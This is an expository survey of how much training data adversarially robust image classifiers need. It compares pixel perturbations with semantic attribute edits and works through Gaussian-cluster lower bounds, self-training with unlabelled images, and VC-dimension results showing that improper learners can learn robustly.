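# How much data robust learning needs: pixel perturbations and semantic edits

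## Robust learning and how its need for data is counted

An image classifier is a function that assigns a label to a picture. Machine learning builds one from training examples, which are correctly labelled pictures, and its accuracy is usually measured as the share of new pictures it labels correctly. A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still fail on pictures that someone has altered on purpose. Researchers call these pictures adversarial examples, and they call a classifier robust if it stays correct under every alteration in an agreed set. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most work on defences rested on the unspoken assumption that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robustness. Whether this is true depends on the adversary and on what one counts when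 measuring the need for data.

### One photograph, two adversaries

A computer represents a greyscale photograph of a face, 100 pixels by 100, as a list x of d = 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A pixel adversary may change every number by up to ε, choosing separately whether to raise or lower each one. This is called an l-infinity perturbation, after the norm that measures a change by its largest entry. Most people would not notice a perturbation with ε = 0.03, which is about eight of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Although each pixel changes only slightly, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images in 10,000 dimensions can reach ε√d = 3.

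An attribute adversary makes semantic edits, which change what the picture shows. It might add glasses to a face, make the face older or change the hair, or it might change the weather in a road scene. It makes the edit with an image generator G, a network that takes the image x and a vector a of k attribute values and returns a new image G(x, a). Here k may be three or six, not 10,000, but adding a pair of dark frames moves some pixels much further than any ε that would escape notice. Neither adversary is a weaker version of the other, because the pixel adversary can make many tiny changes while the attribute adversary can make a few large ones.

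Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, built attribute adversaries out of Fader Networks, generators that can vary each attribute continuously. They attacked a classifier that told men from women in photographs of celebrities with 99.7% accuracy. On 500 test images, an adversary who could change only the eyeglasses attribute brought the accuracy down to 52%. One who could change age, chubbiness and pale skin together brought it down to 1%. But when they tried ten random settings of the eyeglasses attribute and kept the worst, accuracy stayed at 89%. So most of the damage came from the search for a bad setting, and very little from the glasses themselves. A useful definition of robustness therefore has to consider the worst alteration rather than a typical one.

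### Robust error

Both adversaries fit the same definition. A perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may present in its place. For the pixel adversary, U(x) contains every image z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i. For the attribute adversary, U(x) contains every image G(x, a) for which a lies in the permitted range. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) requires only that U(x) is never empty. If U(x) = {x} for every x, the adversary cannot change the input, and the problem reduces to standard learning.

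The robust error of a classifier f is the probability that a fresh example, an input x with its label y, has at least one allowed perturbation that f gets wrong:

robust error of f = P[ f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

An input counts toward the robust error if f mislabels even one z that the adversary could substitute for it. Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correct label is the sign of the number, and f returns the sign of its input. The standard error is zero. If the adversary can shift each input by up to 0.1, it can push any input within 0.1 of zero across zero. Those inputs make up a tenth of the data, so the same f has a robust error of 10%.

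The adversary in this definition acts only after training. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, distinguishes such evasion attacks from poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data. The n training examples are clean, independent draws from the same distribution as the fresh ones. The label y belongs to the unaltered x. This is harmless when the adversary adds glasses and the label is the person's name, but if the adversary ages the face and the label is an age group, a classifier that correctly follows the change would count as wrong.

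### Learners and the classes they compete with

A learner is any procedure that turns n examples into a classifier. Without some restriction, no finite number of examples would be enough, so theorists fix a class H of classifiers, such as all neural networks of one architecture, and compare the learner's result with the best member of H. In the realizable case, some member of H has zero robust error. The agnostic case drops that assumption and only requires the learner to come close to the best member. An adversary can turn a realizable problem into an agnostic one. On the number line, some threshold has zero error if the inputs cannot be shifted, but if an adversary can shift them by 0.1, every threshold has a robust error of at least 10%.

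The most direct way to learn robustly is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. We can't do this exactly for a neural network, because U(x) contains too many images to check and an error count gives an optimizer no gradient to follow. Adversarial training approximates RERM. At each step, it selects some training images, searches for an alteration of each that raises the loss (a smooth stand-in for the error count), and makes an ordinary training update on the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization. If the loss is continuously differentiable and the search has found the worst alteration, the update is also in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In practice, the search may not find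 the worst alteration. For semantic edits, the search would vary the k attribute values fed to the generator instead of the d pixels.

RERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members. For example, a vote among three straight-line classifiers can have a bent boundary, which no single straight-line classifier has. Whether a learner is proper matters a great deal with an adversary but little in standard learning, where choosing the member of H with the fewest training errors already needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

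### Counting examples

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the smallest number n of training examples with which some learner reaches a target error α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. In the realizable case, the learner must return a classifier with robust error at most α. In the agnostic case, the classifier's robust error may exceed that of the best member of H by at most α. Learning theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to α.

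How large n must be depends on how flexible H is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, v, which is the size of the largest set of points that the members of H can label in every possible way. For example, a halfspace classifier divides the space with a flat boundary and gives each side its own label. In the plane, the boundary is a straight line. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. No set of four points can be labelled in every way, as Gourdeau explains by cases. If one point sits inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Four points on one line fail in a similar way, so v = 3. In d dimensions, v = d + 1 (Cullina, Bhagoji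 and Mittal, 2018, *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*), so v = 10,001 for halfspaces on the 100 by 100 photograph.

In standard learning v settles the count. In the realizable case the sample complexity is

(v + log(1/δ)) / α,

up to a constant factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the last gap between the upper and lower bounds. In the agnostic case α² takes the place of α. For halfspaces on the photograph and a target error of 1%, v/α is about a million.

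A related quantity, the dual VC dimension, comes from swapping the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some point. Early bounds on robust learning grew with the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in v. Montasser notes that for many natural classes, including linear ones, it is equal to v or at most polynomially larger.

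### The worst distribution and an easy one

The formula with v is a distribution-free bound, meaning that one learner must succeed with that many examples whatever distribution the data come from. A distribution-specific bound covers only one family of distributions, such as two Gaussian clusters whose centres the learner does not know. The two kinds of bound can differ enormously for the same class of classifiers, so results on robust learning will seem to contradict each other to anyone who confuses the two.

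A toy case without an adversary has 1,001 possible inputs, and H contains every way of labelling them, so v = 1,001. One input has 96% of the probability, and the other 1,000 share the remaining 4% evenly. This weighting follows the proof of the lower bound in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016). Coin flips fix the labels. The learner quickly finds out the common input's label, but that label gives no information about the rare ones. On an unseen rare input, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong half the time, so its expected error is 2% before it has seen any rare inputs. To reach the target error of 1%, it must see half of the rare inputs, each of which turns up on average once in 25,000 draws. That takes about 17,000 examples.

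Suppose only the weights change, so that the common input has probability 99.5% and all the other inputs together have 0.5%. With probability 99.5%, the first example shows the common input and its label. The learner can then guess every other label and still have an error of at most 0.5%, so one example is enough. The number of examples needed has dropped by a factor of 17,000, even though H, v and any distribution-free bound for H are unchanged.

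As Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012) explain in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, calling the VC bound tight means that *some* distribution requires that many examples, not that every distribution does, or that the one behind a particular dataset does. If one distribution requires n examples, the worst case requires at least n. But an increase in the number of examples required for one distribution does not imply an increase in the worst case, or vice versa. For example, an adversary might make an easy distribution require a hundred times as many examples without raising the worst-case requirement, which may already have been that high.

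Something similar happens with halfspaces. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a suitable pair of Gaussian clusters, standard learning needs only one example, while robustness to pixel changes of a fixed size ε takes on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the number rises from 1 to about 100. The distribution-free count for halfspaces is already of order d without an adversary, so at least 10,000 here. Robustness could therefore require more data on the clusters without increasing the amount needed in the worst case.

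Both kinds of bound have strengths and weaknesses. A distribution-free guarantee holds for real photographs, whose distribution nobody can write down, but it may greatly overstate how much data they need. *Samplability makes learning easier*, a 2025 paper, argues that worst-case lower bounds may be too pessimistic, because the hard cases behind them are hard to find and so arguably will not occur in practice. A distribution-specific result avoids this pessimism, but it assumes a model such as two round clusters, which no collection of photographs fits exactly. Montasser adds that such results are harder to organize into a theory because, even without an adversary, no single number plays the role for them that v plays in the worst case.

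### The question from 2019

Joshi and colleagues raised the question of how much data robustness to semantic edits requires. Alongside their experiments, they studied a simplified model with two Gaussian clusters, a linear classifier and an adversary whose edits are linear in k attributes. They assumed that the classifier was already well aligned with the clusters and bounded its robust error in terms of k, where the earlier bound for pixel changes had d. This leaves open how many examples a learner needs to find such a classifier. The bound therefore doesn't establish that robustness to a few attributes takes little data, though k being much smaller than d might suggest it. They called sample complexity bounds a "natural next step" and did not pursue them.

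Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, answered the distribution-free form of the question. They showed that for every perturbation map, including semantic edits, the worst-case need for data is the same as in standard learning, up to a constant factor. The distribution-specific form has no such general answer, and researchers have to derive one for each family of distributions and each kind of edit.

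## Two Gaussian clusters under pixel perturbations

Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian clusters, which are about the simplest classification problem in which robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The image x has d pixels and comes from the distribution N(yθ, σ²I), so x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel. The vector θ is a pattern, unknown to the learner, that appears in one class and is negated in the other. Its length is √d, so its pixels have a typical size of 1, and σ and ε are measured in that unit. The noise level is σ = c·d^(1/4) for a constant c below 1, which is large enough to hide the pattern in any single pixel.

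A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel. If each value counts as one pixel in the model, then d = 196,608, √d is about 443, and d^(1/4) is about 21. The worked example below uses σ = 13.8. At that noise level, one pixel gives almost no information about the label, but a classifier that knew θ could combine the evidence from all the pixels and almost never be wrong.

### One example without an adversary

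The learner sees a single image x with its label y and keeps w = yx as a template. It labels a new image x′ by the sign of the score w·x′, which is computed by multiplying the template and the new image pixel by pixel and summing the products.

The template w is a very poor picture of θ, because it equals θ plus noise about 14 times as long as θ, which puts it at an angle of 86 degrees to the true pattern. It still classifies most new images correctly. The product of a new image's score and its label is positive when the answer is correct, and its average is about θ·θ = d. Its standard deviation is σ times the length of w, which is about σ√d, giving σ²√d = c²d. The average and standard deviation both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio is 1/c² for images of any size. In the colour image the average is 197,000 and the standard deviation 84,000, so the score has the wrong sign about 1%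 of the time. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example gives an error of at most α, with probability very close to 1, whenever σ is at most d^(1/4) / (5√log(1/α)).

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) shorten the argument by rotating the coordinates until θ lies along a single axis. This works because round Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation. The shortcut fails once there is an adversary, since the set of allowed pixel perturbations is a cube, which generally changes under rotation.

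### Averaging away the noise in the template

An adversary who wants to lower the score moves every pixel by ε against the sign of the template at that pixel, which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Random noise partly cancels when summed over many pixels, but these changes all lower the score. With ε = 1/4, less than 2% of the noise already in each pixel, the attack lowers the score of the one-example template by about 540,000. The average score before the attack was only 197,000, so the classifier gets almost every attacked image wrong.

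Nearly all of that damage comes from the training image's noise, which remains in the template. If w were exactly θ, the same attack could take away at most εd, about 49,000. The learner reduces the noise in w by averaging yx over n examples, which divides it by √n. Cagnetta and colleagues identify the product of the remaining noise and the perturbation as the term that matters. This term is of order εdσ/√n, and it drops below the signal d once n exceeds ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

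Schmidt and colleagues proved this for σ up to d^(1/4)/32. For ε between d^(-1/4)/4 and 1/4, the sample mean has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once n ≥ 64ε²√d. For smaller ε, one example is still enough. The upper limit on ε is well below 1. At ε = 1, the adversary could erase a pattern whose pixels all have size 1, and no amount of data would help.

For the colour image, the range is 0.012 to 0.25, and at 0.25 the theorem's bound is about 1,770 examples. The constants in this bound are loose. With the larger noise of the worked example, a direct calculation shows that about 22 examples are enough for any θ. With that many examples, the adversary can reduce the average score of 197,000 by at most 153,000, leaving 44,000, which is 2.3 times the random noise of 19,000.

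### Why every learner pays

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can need much less data than the sample mean, whatever kind of classifier it returns and however much computation it uses. A method with the correct θ built in would need no data, so they draw each pixel of θ from a standard normal distribution and bound the average robust error over these draws from below. For any method, at least one θ must give a robust error at least as high as this average.

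The first step is to ask what the data reveal. Given n examples with sample mean w, Bayes' rule yields a Gaussian posterior distribution for θ. Its mean is

m = n/(n + σ²) · w,

and its variance is σ²/(n + σ²) in each pixel. To someone who has seen the data but not θ, a fresh image with label +1 therefore has the distribution N(m, s²I), and one with label −1 has the distribution N(−m, s²I), where s combines the noise in the image with the remaining uncertainty about θ.

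Suppose that no pixel of m is larger than ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract m from every positive image and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the distribution N(0, s²I), so the attacked image carries no information about its label. If a classifier outputs +1 on a fraction p of such images, it is wrong on a fraction 1 − p of the positives and p of the negatives, so its error averaged over the two classes is one half for any p.

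What remains is to check how often m fits inside the ε-cube. Averaged over θ and the training data, m has the same distribution as √(n/(n + σ²)) · v, where v consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The largest of these is very unlikely to exceed 2√(2 log d). So if

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d),

m fits with probability at least 1 − 1/d, and the expected robust error of any learner is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. With σ of order d^(1/4), the threshold is of order ε²√d / log d, which differs from the upper bound only by the logarithm. The error of one half cannot be raised, since a classifier that always answers +1 is right on one whole class under any attack.

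This adversary computes one perturbation per class from the training data, without using the classifier, and applies it to every image in that class. This defeats every learner trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the observation that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. The same perturbations could instead shift the class means, so the bound also covers a test distribution that has drifted by up to ε in each pixel, without any attack on individual images.

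They also give two reasons the result might not apply to real images. The noise could be much smaller than d^(1/4), or the learner could have prior knowledge of θ. The proof requires a learner that must handle most possible patterns, including ones that look like static, whereas a convolutional network has some assumptions about images built in.

### The exact count for a colour image

For the colour image with σ = 13.8 and ε = 1/4, the threshold ε²σ²/(8 log d) is about 0.12, so the lower bound does not rule out success with a single example. The bound describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, but its constants are too loose to give a useful minimum at d = 196,608.

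Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) found the exact answer in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They began with a classifier that knows the distribution. If the adversary can turn a positive image and a negative image into the same picture, no classifier gets both right. Pairing up as many such images as possible therefore gives a lower bound on every classifier's robust error, and they proved that some classifier attains this bound. For two Gaussian clusters, the best pairing comes from sliding the clusters towards each other by a fixed vector, as far as the adversary's budget allows, and a linear classifier attains the resulting bound.

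Against pixel perturbations, this slide sets every pixel of θ smaller than ε to zero and shrinks the others by ε. The best robust classifier ignores the zeroed pixels and weights the rest by their shrunken values. This generally loses some standard accuracy, because the best classifier for unaltered images also uses the small pixels. The conflict arises because the adversary's perturbations form a cube while the noise is spherical. When the two shapes match, one classifier is best for every ε. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy even with unlimited data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a result that unequal class sizes can also make robustness and standard accuracy conflict.

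A learner with n examples is in the same position, with the posterior mean m in place of θ and slightly more noise. Bhagoji and colleagues used this to calculate the smallest expected robust error that any learner can reach after n examples, for θ drawn as in the proof above. For the colour image with ε = 1/4, their formula gives an error of 49% after one example and just under 1% after ten. One example is enough for a standard error of 1%, so robust learning needs ten times as much data here. For very large d, the formula implies that the number of examples needed is of order ε²√d / log d, the lower of the two figures from Schmidt and colleagues. The best learner beats the sample mean because it ignores the pixels where m is small and relies on the minority where m is well above ε.

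A tenfold increase is modest and depends on the standard problem being very easy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rescaled the noise so that standard learning needs n₀ examples, instead of one, to reach an error of at most a third. Robust learning then needs about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, ignoring constants and the logarithm. For the colour image with ε = 1/4, this factor falls to 1 when n₀ is about 770. For larger n₀, the model no longer predicts a gap of this kind. The two-cluster model proves that robust learning can need more data, but it gives little reason to expect a large multiple for a task that already needs tens of thousands of photographs.

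### More examples than pixels

All these results concern values of n far below d. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied how fast the learner approaches the best possible classifier when n is large. They allowed the noise to have any covariance matrix Σ, known or unknown to the learner. The adversary may add any vector from a set that is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin, so a weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, as is the reverse of any allowed perturbation. The set can be the cube of pixel perturbations, a Euclidean ball, or a flat set that lets the adversary move only along k directions. The flat set will later represent linear attribute edits.

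The best classifier has the same form for all these sets. Let s be the allowed perturbation closest to θ, with distance measured relative to the noise, so that the length of a vector u is √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u). Subtract s from the mean and label x by the sign of wᵀx, where

w = Σ⁻¹(θ − s).

The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r is twice the length of θ − s, which is the distance between the two cluster centres after the adversary has pushed them closer together. The smallest possible robust error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r/2. With no adversary, s = 0 and r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio.

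Dan and colleagues give an example of two problems that are equally easy without an adversary but very different with one. The noise level is 1 in every pixel, and ε is 6/√d. One pattern has 6/√d in each pixel, and the other has 6 in a single pixel and zero elsewhere. Both have length 6, so without an adversary the best error is below one in a million for either. The adversary can erase the first pattern completely, which makes the best robust error 50%. It can subtract only 6/√d from the 6 in the second pattern, so the error there hardly changes when d is large.

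To learn the classifier, they estimate θ and Σ from the examples, compute the allowed perturbation closest to the estimated mean and use the formula for w. The excess error, meaning the robust error above the best possible, is then at most of order

r · exp(−r²/8) · d/n.

No learner can improve on exp(−r²/8) · d/n by more than lower-order terms in the exponent. The proof starts from a standard problem with signal-to-noise ratio r and moves its centres apart by the allowed perturbation that best lines up with the mean. In the resulting robust problem, the adversary can undo the move and restore the original. Any learner that does well on the robust problem must therefore do at least as well on the standard one, so the known limits for standard learning also apply to robust learning.

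Robust and standard learning need essentially the same amount of data at equal r. The adversary increases the amount needed only by lowering r. If it lowers r from 6 to 4, the factor exp(−r²/8) rises about twelvefold, and the learner needs about twelve times as many examples for the same excess error. For an adversary with a Euclidean budget and noise of 1 per pixel, Dan and colleagues found that this increase can range from a constant factor, when ε is of order 1/|θ| or less, to a factor exponential in d.

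This is consistent with the √d of Schmidt and colleagues because the two results cover different ranges and measure different things. The rate d/n describes how fast a classifier approaches the best one, and it relies on accurate estimates of the mean and the covariance, which take well over 200,000 examples for the colour image. Schmidt and colleagues worked with n of order √d, very well separated clusters and a fixed target of 1%. Their sample mean meets that target but does not converge to the best robust classifier, since with unlimited data it becomes θ instead of θ − s. Dan and colleagues simulated this with 50 pixels, noise of 1 and ε = 0.1. In one of their settings, the pattern has 1.1 in the first pixel and 0.1 in the other 49. The best classifier uses only the first pixel and has a robust error of 15.9%, while the sample mean still puts weight on the other 49 and levels off at 19.9%.

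### Attacks that favour some directions

A third range lies between these two, where n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. Here theorists can often calculate the error of a particular training method exactly, not just up to constants. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) does this for linear classifiers and an adversary that can move the input anywhere within an ellipsoid, and so further in some directions than in others. In its model, the images form a single Gaussian cloud and a noisy linear rule assigns the labels, so the model is related to the two-cluster one but not the same. The classifier is also trained against an ellipsoid, which need not match the adversary's.

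They split the robust error into the standard error and the probability that an image is correctly classified but close enough to the boundary for the adversary to push it across. In the limit, both parts depend on a few summary numbers, which solve a system of eight equations. They then grouped the directions into blocks that differ in how much they vary, how much they matter for the label and how easily the adversary can move them. Defending some directions reduces standard accuracy, but defending others does not. When data are plentiful, the choice of defence matters only if the directions are of different types. Spreading the defence evenly over all directions also worked well.

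This is closer to attribute edits than a cube of pixel changes is, but the adversary can still move at least a little in every direction. In the version with two blocks, each block holds a fixed share of the d dimensions and so grows with d, whereas an editor with three or six attributes has a fixed k. Other exact results cover different attacks and data models. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives limits for attacks that leave the true label unchanged, and it cites work by Clarysse and colleagues (2022) on perturbations along the signal direction in data without noise. In the model described in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024), k hidden Gaussian variables generate the whole image, but the adversary still perturbs its d coordinates. Assuming that the data has few dimensions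 is different from assuming that the attack does, and a bound for one case does not transfer to the other.

### Images without labels

In the Gaussian model, most of the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled. Carmon and colleagues proved this for self-training. The learner first averages yx over n₀ labelled examples, as before, and gets a classifier that is right about two thirds of the time on unaltered images and has no useful robustness. It then uses this classifier to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled images and averages again, with the guesses in place of the labels, to get a second classifier.

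Wrong guesses do little harm. Each correct guess adds θ to the total and each wrong one subtracts it, so guesses that are right two thirds of the time leave about a third of the pattern in the average, and a sixth is enough for the proof. Shrinking a linear classifier's template doesn't change its predictions, so only the template's direction matters. As the number of images grows, the noise in the average goes to zero and the direction approaches that of θ. With labels, 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. Self-training reaches the same error with n₀ labels and 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled images. The total number of images is still of the same order, as the lower bound requires, but self-training needs no more labels than standard learning.

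Two other papers of the same year reached this conclusion for the original noise level, where standard learning takes one example. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) adapts the sample mean in much the same way as Carmon and colleagues. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows most clearly what each kind of data contributes. Unlabelled images reveal the line along which the two clusters lie, and the one labelled image shows which end is positive. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) shows that the gap also persists in a more general Gaussian model, where the learner has to estimate an offset as well as a direction.

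Unlabelled images help less when some of them don't come from the two clusters. Carmon and colleagues considered a pool in which only some images contain the pattern and the rest are noise. If half are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant images, so the pool must be four times as large as one with only relevant images. If a tenth are relevant, it must be a hundred times as large. Unlabelled images are cheap, but collecting many irrelevant ones can cancel much of the saving.

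### Black and white pixels

Schmidt and colleagues then changed the distribution and kept the same adversary. In their Bernoulli model, every pixel is either −1 or +1, as in a scan of black ink on white paper, and so is every entry of the pattern θ. Each pixel of an image independently agrees with yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. The bias τ is of order d^(-1/4), which makes standard learning as easy as in the Gaussian model. For d = 196,608 and τ = 0.0585, each pixel agrees with the pattern only 56% of the time, but the template w = yx from a single example has an error of at most 1%.

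Linear classifiers again need more data to be robust. The attack lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so the template has to match θ well enough to make up for the loss. After a few examples the learner still cannot reliably determine the sign of each θᵢ, and its expected score on a fresh image is too small. Schmidt and colleagues showed that the robust error of any linear classifier stays close to one half, on average over θ, until n is of order ε²d / log d. Linear classifiers can withstand only an ε of order τ here, and at that scale the requirement is about √d, up to the logarithm, as in the Gaussian model. Once ε exceeds 3τ, or 0.18 in the example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, even with unlimited data.

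Rounding each pixel before applying the template, to +1 if it is at least zero and to −1 otherwise, removes the problem. An adversary with ε = 0.8 can turn a +1 into 0.2, but no adversary with ε below 1 can make a +1 negative or a −1 positive, so rounding restores the original image exactly. The template from one example then has the same 1% error with the adversary as without, and the tolerable ε rises from less than 0.18 to anything below 1. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step also helps neural networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

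Rounding has no such effect on the Gaussian clusters. Their pixel values are continuous, some always lie close to the cut-off, and the lower bound covers all classifiers, including those that round. So two distributions that are equally easy to learn without an adversary can differ by a factor of about √d in the data needed when there is one. In the Bernoulli model, this factor applies only to learners that must output a halfspace in the original pixels. A learner that can apply a threshold before the halfspace avoids it.

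## Any perturbation map and any class of finite VC dimension

In the Bernoulli model, robustness takes extra data only if the learner must output a halfspace in the original pixels. The form of the output matters even more when the learner knows nothing about the distribution. If it must return a member of H, it cannot robustly learn some classes with v = 1, no matter how many examples it sees. If it may return a vote among members, it needs the same number of examples in the worst case as in standard learning, up to a constant factor, for every perturbation map. Researchers established this between 2018 and 2026.

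### Treating robust errors as ordinary errors

The obvious approach is to apply the standard theory to robust errors in place of ordinary ones. Cullina and colleagues did this in 2018 by giving each classifier a third possible answer. A corrupted classifier answers as usual at x if the original gives the same answer everywhere in U(x). Otherwise it gives an answer that counts as wrong whatever the label. The adversarial VC dimension, a, is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. RERM then needs at most order

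(a log(a/α) + log(1/δ)) / α²

examples in the agnostic case. With that many, the share of robust errors on the training set is close to the true robust error for every member of H at once, so the member that does best in training is nearly the best overall. Learning theorists call this uniform convergence.

For halfspaces, a is d + 1 under any attack with a bounded norm, including pixel perturbations, so it equals v. A halfspace is robustly correct on an example if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary and farther from it than the adversary can move the example. After a suitable rescaling, this distance is a linear function of the classifier's d + 1 parameters, as the score is in standard learning, so the number of possible patterns is the same. If the adversary can move inputs without limit in some directions, a falls by one for each independent direction, because a robust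 halfspace has to ignore those directions. With three such directions, a is 9,998 for the 100 by 100 photograph instead of 10,001.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) found a less favourable answer for linear classifiers because they measured Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class can fit random labels. They studied scores w·x with a limit W on the length of w. Without an adversary, bounds for this class depend on W and on the length of the images, but not on the number of pixels d. The loss of score from a pixel attack, ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), can be as large as εW√d. This loss varies between classifiers and adds a term of order εW√d/√n to the Rademacher complexity. The factor √d disappears if W limits the sum of the absolute weights instead. These findings are consistent with the result for unrestricted halfspaces, where v already includes the number of pixels.

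Outside the linear case, a can be much larger than v. Cullina and colleagues considered points with whole-number coordinates in d dimensions and classifiers that answer +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else. No classifier answers +1 at two points, so v = 1. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1, it can make a classifier answer +1 on any input in a cube around the classifier's positive point. For a suitable set of d inputs, all labelled −1, every subset has a cube that contains it and none of the other inputs, so a is at least d.

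When a is large, the bound is useless, but the problem isn't necessarily hard. In this example, a learner could place its positive point at random in a huge region, where the point would almost never matter.

### Why a single classifier may not be enough

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, built a class for which no such workaround exists. It starts from 3n inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier answers +1 everywhere except at n private points, which lie in the perturbation sets of n different inputs. The adversary can therefore make it answer −1 at those n inputs but not at the other 2n. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n inputs. No two classifiers share a private point, so v is at most 1. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that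 answers −1 at both and another that answers −1 at just one, and those two classifiers would share a private point.

For any one of these classifiers, we can spread the data evenly over the 2n inputs where it is robust, all labelled +1, which makes the problem realizable. A learner with n examples sees at most n of these inputs and can't tell which of the remaining inputs carry data. A proper learner must return a member of the class, and every member is vulnerable at n inputs. Even if the learner picks one whose vulnerable inputs are all unseen, about half of them will carry data, for a robust error of about a quarter. Formally, for some choice of distribution, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues joined such classes for every n into a single class, still with v = 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

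Yet the majority vote of any three of the classifiers built for the same n has no robust errors on these data. At most one of the three outputs −1 at any given point, so the vote is +1 everywhere.

The same 2019 paper proved that a learner that takes a vote among predictors can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension under every perturbation map. To get a pool of candidate voters, the learner runs RERM on every subset of v training examples, up to a constant factor in the subset size. It then adds every perturbation of every example to the training set. A boosting algorithm picks voters one at a time, each time giving more weight to the inputs that earlier voters got wrong, until at least five ninths of the voters are right on each perturbed input. Finally, the learner reduces the number of voters to about the dual VC dimension, written v* here.

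Each voter depends on about v examples, so about v·v* examples determine the whole vote. If so few examples determine a classifier that is robustly correct on the entire training set, the classifier is unlikely to do much worse on new data. This argument, called sample compression, gives a bound of order v·v*/α in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors.

The dual VC dimension v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. For v = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound has a factor of about 20,000, compared with 10 in standard learning. For halfspaces, v* is of order v, so the factor is of order v², or a hundred million for the photograph before dividing by α. The computation is also impractical because the number of RERM runs grows like n^v.

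### Bounds that depended on the perturbation set

For several years, avoiding v* required an assumption about U, such as that no set U(x) has more than |U| members. Under that assumption, n examples have at most n|U| perturbations between them. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label N points in at most about (eN/v)^v ways. With N = n|U|, the logarithm of this number is v log(en|U|/v), which grows only logarithmically with |U|. A single run of RERM achieves the resulting bound, of order v log|U|/α up to other logarithms, which Montasser credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Their first bound was proportional to |U| log|U|. For proper learners, a factor of log|U| is sometimes unavoidable, as the class with private points shows.

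This bound is good if the adversary has few options, but pixel perturbations allow very many. With ε = 0.03 and whole grey levels, each pixel of the photograph can take 15 values, so |U| is 15 to the power 10,000 and log|U| is about 27,000.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) relaxed the comparison instead. The adversary has radius ε, but the learner only has to do as well as the best member of H does against a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)ε. The slack lets a finite set of points stand in for the whole ball of perturbations. The paper proved a bound of order

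D·v·log(1 + 1/γ) / α²

in the agnostic case, up to logarithms. Here D is the doubling dimension of the input space, which is of order d for images with d pixels. A variant of the popular method of adding random noise to the input and smoothing the predictions also works, but its bound is exponential in D. For the photograph with γ = 0.1, taking D = d, the factor D log(1 + 1/γ) is about 24,000, close to the one for finite sets. Tolerance therefore removed v* at the price of a factor of d.

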